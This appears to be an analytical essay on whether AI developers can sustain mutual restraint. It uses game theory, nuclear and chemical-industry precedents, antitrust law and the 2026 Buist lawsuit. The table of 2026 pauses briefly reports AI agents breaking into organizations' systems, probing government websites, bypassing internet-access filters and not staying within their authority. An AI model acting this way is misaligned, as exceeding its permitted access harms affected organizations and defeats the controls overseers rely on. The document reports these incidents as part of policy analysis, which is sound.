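INPO's influence depended partly on that regulator. INPO's inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its operator did little. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. Embarrassment in front of colleagues had not been enough to bring about this change until the regulator added the much larger penalty of a shutdown.

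INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the regulator's had caught the damage earlier.

American nuclear operators also had less reason to deviate than AI developers do. In the 1980s most were local monopolies with prices set by state regulators. An operator that skipped maintenance might save money, but it couldn't take its neighbour's customers. In the careful/hasty game, this would lower the payoff for lone haste from 15 to much closer to the 10 for mutual care. If it fell to 11, for example, δ* would be only 0.2. The operators also had no contest that one of them could win, and they expected to run their plants for decades, so the last period was far off.

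### The chemical industry without sanctions

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded in 1988, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, accident prevention and other subjects that every member had to accept.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the scheme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the reports of toxic chemical emissions that plants had to file with the government. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made firms improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

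They blamed the lack of sanctions. In those years, members reported their own progress with no required outside check, and the association imposed no explicit penalty on firms that fell behind. A company could benefit from the scheme's reputation while others did the work. Careful members also get no extra reward if the public can't tell which members are careful.

Companies chose whether to join the scheme, so members and non-members may have differed in ways the data don't show. Non-members may also have improved because the scheme put pressure on the whole industry, in which case comparing the two groups would understate its effect.

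Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used later data and statistical methods meant to deal with the first problem. In one 2013 study, they found that the scheme raised members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent relative to similar plants, and in another that it reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. The difference makes sense if firms mostly take the precautions that protect themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

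| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from dropping precautions alone | Small, because operators didn't compete for customers | Larger, because members sold competing products |
| Detection | Visits by experienced peers | Mostly firms' own reports |
| Punishment | Poor grades seen by other chief executives, with a regulator able to close the plant | No explicit penalty |
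| Harm from one member's failure | Large for every operator | Large after a disaster, small for everyday pollution |
| Expected length of the relationship | Decades | Decades |

Firms in both industries expected to keep dealing with each other, so patience doesn't explain why one scheme seems to have worked better. Differences in detection, punishment and the gain from deviating are better explanations, though two cases can't show how much each contributed. AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one firm's accident would hurt them all. But they compete for customers more as the chemical companies do, and a developer that deviates could gain far more than a chemical company that polluted more than it had promised.

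### The pauses of 2026

Both leading American developers slowed some of their work in 2026. Most of the pauses followed trouble with the company's own models.

| Company and time | What it paused or delayed | Reason | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Training its latest models for deployment by reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Stronger safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until August 28 |
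| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Safety and security work after its models had broken into three organizations' systems during badly configured tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Agents had got around limits on their internet access | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
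| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests | Past the planned October date |
| Anthropic, from November 30 | Initial training of its latest model | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks |

OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News agencies disagreed about what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to an agent that bypassed a filter on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

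Little evidence suggests that either company was matching the other's restraint. Their August pauses overlapped, but each was dealing with its own incidents. Anthropic kept developing new models through the autumn, as shown by the unreleased ones METR learned of. OpenAI also complained that it didn't know whether other labs followed comparable standards, and a firm that can't see whether its rivals are careful can't make its own care depend on theirs.

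A pause after a firm's own incident is weak evidence of mutual enforcement, because the firm would probably have paused anyway. Suppose a breach convinces a developer that rushing its next model would cost it another 6 in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. Its payoff from rushing while its rival is careful falls from 15 to 9, which is less than the 10 it gets from mutual care. It would then stay careful against a careful rival without any threat of punishment, even at δ = 0.

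The same point holds if an observer isn't sure which explanation is right. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the firms are enforcing restraint on each other. If a firm would pause after a serious incident 95 percent of the time with mutual enforcement and 90 percent of the time without it, seeing a pause raises that estimate only to 31 percent.

Anthropic's November delay is somewhat stronger evidence of restraint, because Amodei didn't present it as a response to one particular breach. But it came with no threat to rivals that kept racing and no promise to those that slowed down.

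The lack of visible retaliation doesn't rule out mutual enforcement, because firms that successfully deter one another never have to retaliate. Better evidence of enforcement would be a firm that had no incident of its own but slowed down after verifying that a rival was slowing down, or a firm that lost something because its rivals noticed it had dropped a precaution. Researchers can watch players in laboratory experiments respond to each other round by round, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly responded to what their own models had done.

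## How could developers settle on restraint, and does competition law allow it?

At δ = 0.9, two developers can sustain mutual care, but mutual haste is also an equilibrium. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other and how much it would lose by being wrong. Talking could help them coordinate, but American competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

### The cost of being careful alone

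In 2011, Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed a criterion for when players will select cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They listed properties that a reasonable selection rule should have and derived a stricter threshold than δ*:

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

Unlike the formula for δ*, this formula includes S, the payoff from being careful alone. For the careful/hasty game it gives (15 − 10 + 6 − 2)/(15 − 2) = 9/13, or about 0.69, the same as the risk-dominance threshold. Blonski and colleagues found in experiments that when δ* and this stricter threshold predicted different changes in cooperation, the stricter threshold's prediction was correct.

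| Payoff from lone care | δ needed to sustain restraint | δ needed to select it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Developers can make going first less risky by starting small. In the earlier example of precautions at level e, the selection threshold is 2e/(1 + e), which is 0.67 at the best common level of 0.5 but only 0.18 at a level of 0.1. Two wary firms could therefore begin with a modest common test and expand it once both have complied.

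If Amodei (2026) is right, hiring also raises a firm's payoff from being careful alone, without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to show that they fit in. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while it sets an example on safety.

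Being the first to act carefully is riskier when there are more firms. Suppose there are five developers with the same payoffs, and a careful firm gets 2 if even one rival is hasty. At δ = 0.8, a firm should start being careful only if it sees at least a 27 percent chance that all four rivals will too. If the rivals choose independently, the firm has to be about 72 percent sure that each one will be careful.

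### What can talk achieve?

At δ = 0.9, a firm that promises to be careful does better by keeping its promise if the other firm believes it and responds with care, since keeping it yields 100 and breaking it yields 69. But a firm that intends to be hasty would make the same promise, because it earns 69 if its rival starts out careful and only 60 if its rival is hasty from the beginning. The promise therefore reveals little, since a firm wants to be believed whatever it plans to do. Robert Aumann raised this problem in 1990.

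A firm can make its promise more convincing by giving something up first. Suppose A publicly sacrifices an amount c. If A plans to exploit a careful rival, it can get at most 69 − c. When c is above 9, that is less than the 60 it would get from an ordinary race, so B can infer that A plans to be careful. A gains from the sacrifice as long as c is below 40, because mutual care is worth 100. Anthropic's six-week training delay could work as such a signal, but a rival would have to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying.

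Firms can also lead by example. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, points out that standard collusion theory assumes firms know one another's strategies but doesn't explain how they learned them. In his model, firms know only that rivals will at least match a price increase up to some limit, and that a failure to match will bring back the old price. They don't know who will lead or how far. Prices rise, but they settle below the highest level the firms could sustain if they fully understood one another's strategies.

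The same thing happens when firms can choose how much precaution to take. If A raises its precautions and B matches them one period later, A bears the extra cost alone in the meantime. A therefore does best by raising its precautions to δ/2. At δ = 0.9 that is 0.45, close to the level of 0.5 that is best for the two firms jointly. At δ = 0.6 it is only 0.30, although the firms could sustain 0.5 if they both started there. Each firm would also prefer the other to go first, so both may wait.

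### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Two sellers of an identical good can coordinate on one number, such as a price, but developers would first have to agree on what to restrain. Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the general idea but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer that trained at full speed but delayed its releases would comply with Musk's version of restraint and violate Amodei's. Two firms with these different understandings could therefore punish each other, each sincerely believing that the other had broken the agreement.

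Developers could define restraint as a checkpoint. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate. Once a model reached that level, its developer would have to meet specified alignment standards before going further. Developers could also define restraint as a limit on training compute, on how they structure training runs, or on the use of AI to improve AI.

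A limit on AI-driven research would be especially hard to define. Amodei has compared such a limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, but satellites can count missiles. The New Indian Express objects that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It suggests a better guide is the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned the nuclear tests that other countries could see but not underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance.

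### When does parallel restraint become an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't stop rivals from behaving alike. Economists can describe two firms as colluding based on their strategies, but a court asks how the firms came to follow them. Harrington describes three categories.

| Category | How the firms reach an understanding | Status for prices | Possible equivalent for developers |
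| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscious parallelism | They watch and respond, without express communication | Lawful | B lengthens its tests after seeing A do so |
| Concerted action | They communicate directly, for example about intentions, but don't expressly agree | Grey area | A announces that it would slow down if others did, and they follow |
| Explicit collusion | They exchange assurances about what each will do | Illegal | A and B agree on a maximum training run |

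A trigger strategy can therefore be lawful. If two neighbouring petrol stations each learn just by watching the other that a price cut would start a price war, neither breaks the law by acting on that understanding. But developers can settle on restraint most easily by exchanging clear assurances, which are also the best evidence of an agreement.

Making the assurances public doesn't necessarily protect the firms. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court held that competitors can form an unlawful conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a plan, even without a previous agreement. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if rivals verifiably did the same, which was at least close to such an invitation. Lawfare called a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the antitrust problem, because a market leader was offering to stop developing its most lucrative products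 if its competitors stopped too.

### Can safety justify an agreement?

If a court finds an agreement, it usually applies one of two tests. Some agreements, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal per se, so the court won't consider their benefits. For others, it applies the "rule of reason" and weighs their good and bad effects on competition. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. They think it would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule.

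The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. Without deciding whether bidding was dangerous, the Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

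This is a serious obstacle for developers, whose case for a joint slowdown is that competition makes AI more dangerous. But the Court left room for professional rules that regulate and promote competition. Developers could argue that a shared test or a common format for reporting incidents helps buyers compare products. That argument is much harder to make for a cap on how fast developers may improve their AI.

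The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits liability to actual rather than triple damages for members that notify the government in time. A joint laboratory for safety research could qualify. But the statute generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, so a promise by each company to slow its own training would probably fall outside it. A 2004 amendment extended the protection to organizations that develop standards, but not to the companies that participate in those organizations.

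### From an open letter to a lawsuit

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes the labs as the signatories, but employees who sign an open letter don't ordinarily commit their employers to anything. The letter is good evidence that people at rival firms saw themselves in the same race, but weaker evidence that the firms had agreed to end it.

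On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress", and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Of these, Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

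He asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, understood the request to cover talks about joint limits on the pace of development, although a waiver for conversations sounds narrower than one for the limits themselves.

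Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Business Today adds that Lehane thought the three companies could cooperate on safety without a waiver, and that they were reportedly creating an industry standards body.

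On September 18, four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. It accuses the four companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and seeks triple damages and a court order to stop.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

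The replies are weak evidence of a specific bargain. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Altman committed OpenAI to evaluators without accepting a limit on speed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither had fully endorsed the plan. Lehane's confirmation of private talks helps the plaintiffs more, but those talks could have covered safety without any promise to slow down. The companies can also point out that most of their 2026 pauses followed problems with their own models.

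### The White House accord and what followed

The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence eleven days after the suit. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord could help firms expect similar precautions from one another, but it does little to protect a signatory if another ignores it.

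Presidential support wouldn't by itself make a private agreement lawful. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval didn't protect them, because they hadn't used the formal procedure Congress had set out for getting immunity.

In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the lawsuit and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to let it separate in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies had an agreement or whether it would have been illegal.

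In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and a broader framework for pacing. Anthropic said it had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Mowshowitz noted in December that Amodei presented them as a minimum and opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws.

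OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI innovation, rather than any single lab, company or interest group. Companies that jointly ask for a law are in a much safer legal position than companies that agree on a pace themselves, because American antitrust law generally protects petitions to the government. Even the plaintiffs in *Buist* don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

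### Who gains from a slower frontier?

When firms fix prices, buyers lose more than the firms gain, because some people who would have bought at the lower price buy nothing. A joint slowdown also hurts buyers, because the products they use improve later, but it could protect them and everyone else from accidents.

In the careful/hasty game, mutual care raises the two firms' combined profit by 8, from 12 to 20 per period. If slower improvement costs buyers 20, restraint benefits society only if safety gains to everyone outside the firms are worth more than 12. Safety gains can easily be large enough when a catastrophe is possible. If a slowdown cost users $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, cutting the probability of catastrophe by just over one percentage point would outweigh the users' loss. However, American courts are usually reluctant to make this comparison because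 they look for benefits in the market where competition suffers, and most people harmed by an AI disaster might never have been customers in that market.

The plaintiffs argue that competitors have no right to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. In their complaint, they call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Individual accountability is a serious alternative to a joint slowdown, since strong liability could make each developer careful whatever its rivals did, but liability deters developers less when the damage would exceed their assets.

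Joint restraint can also reduce safety. In 1969 the US government accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies could likewise turn a minimum testing standard into a maximum, because a firm that tested for longer would make the others look bad.

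Critics also doubt that the industry's leaders can judge their own proposals fairly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that Amodei's worries weren't strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks without one.

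The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would have a similar effect to a cartel, because only established companies could afford to comply. A fixed compliance cost of $50 million would take half the revenue of a firm that earns $100 million, but 0.1% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Exempting small firms reduces this problem, but a small firm with a very capable model could then avoid the rules. The New Indian Express recalls George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

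Supporters of pacing can answer that extra time is valuable now. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Slower product improvement is also easier to reverse than a catastrophe. And if each company fears falling behind, telling one to slow down by itself won't solve the problem.

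Fear of antitrust law may also discourage cooperation that is legal. Lawfare proposes that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. New guidance would reassure companies about government enforcement, but it wouldn't stop consumers from suing.

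The case for an exemption is strongest for sharing test methods and incident reports, which need not limit anyone's progress, and weakest for a limit on the pace of development that the companies set themselves. They would have an incentive to choose a pace that suited their profits, and outsiders would have no say.

### Changing the incentives

A waiver makes it easier for firms to coordinate, but leaves each with the same temptation to deviate. Regulation can reduce that temptation. The examples below make small, illustrative changes to the careful/hasty game.

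| Arrangement | Change in payoffs | δ to sustain restraint | δ to select it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private restraint without legal risk | None | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Private restraint with legal risk | Expected legal costs of 1 per period lower mutual care to 9 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Waiver | Removes those legal costs | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Standards body | A hasty firm loses certification worth 1 per period | 0.44 | 0.58 |
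| Moderate regulation | A hasty firm expects a fine of 3 per period | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Strong regulation | A hasty firm expects a fine above 5 per period | 0 | 0 |

Legal costs of 4 per period would eliminate the firms' gain from mutual care. A waiver could prevent that loss and let them exchange assurances, but a firm that expected its rivals to race would still race. The waiver also couldn't bind a firm that stayed out.

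A standards body could help firms agree on what counts as a breach, and customers who insisted on its certificate would automatically punish a hasty firm. The penalty would be small if customers didn't care about certification. Members might also weaken the standard to avoid failing it.

If the expected fine is above 5, care is each firm's best choice whatever its rival does, so the firms don't need to trust one another, agree on a punishment or value the future. Regulation can also cover companies that would never join a voluntary agreement, which is why Amodei considers it the most effective way to pace development. However, an American law would have limited reach over developers abroad.

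The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If a regulator catches a hasty firm only one time in four, the fine must exceed 20 to have the same effect. Discussing Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, Karpf argues that banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposed federal framework. The framework would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release, but the centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.
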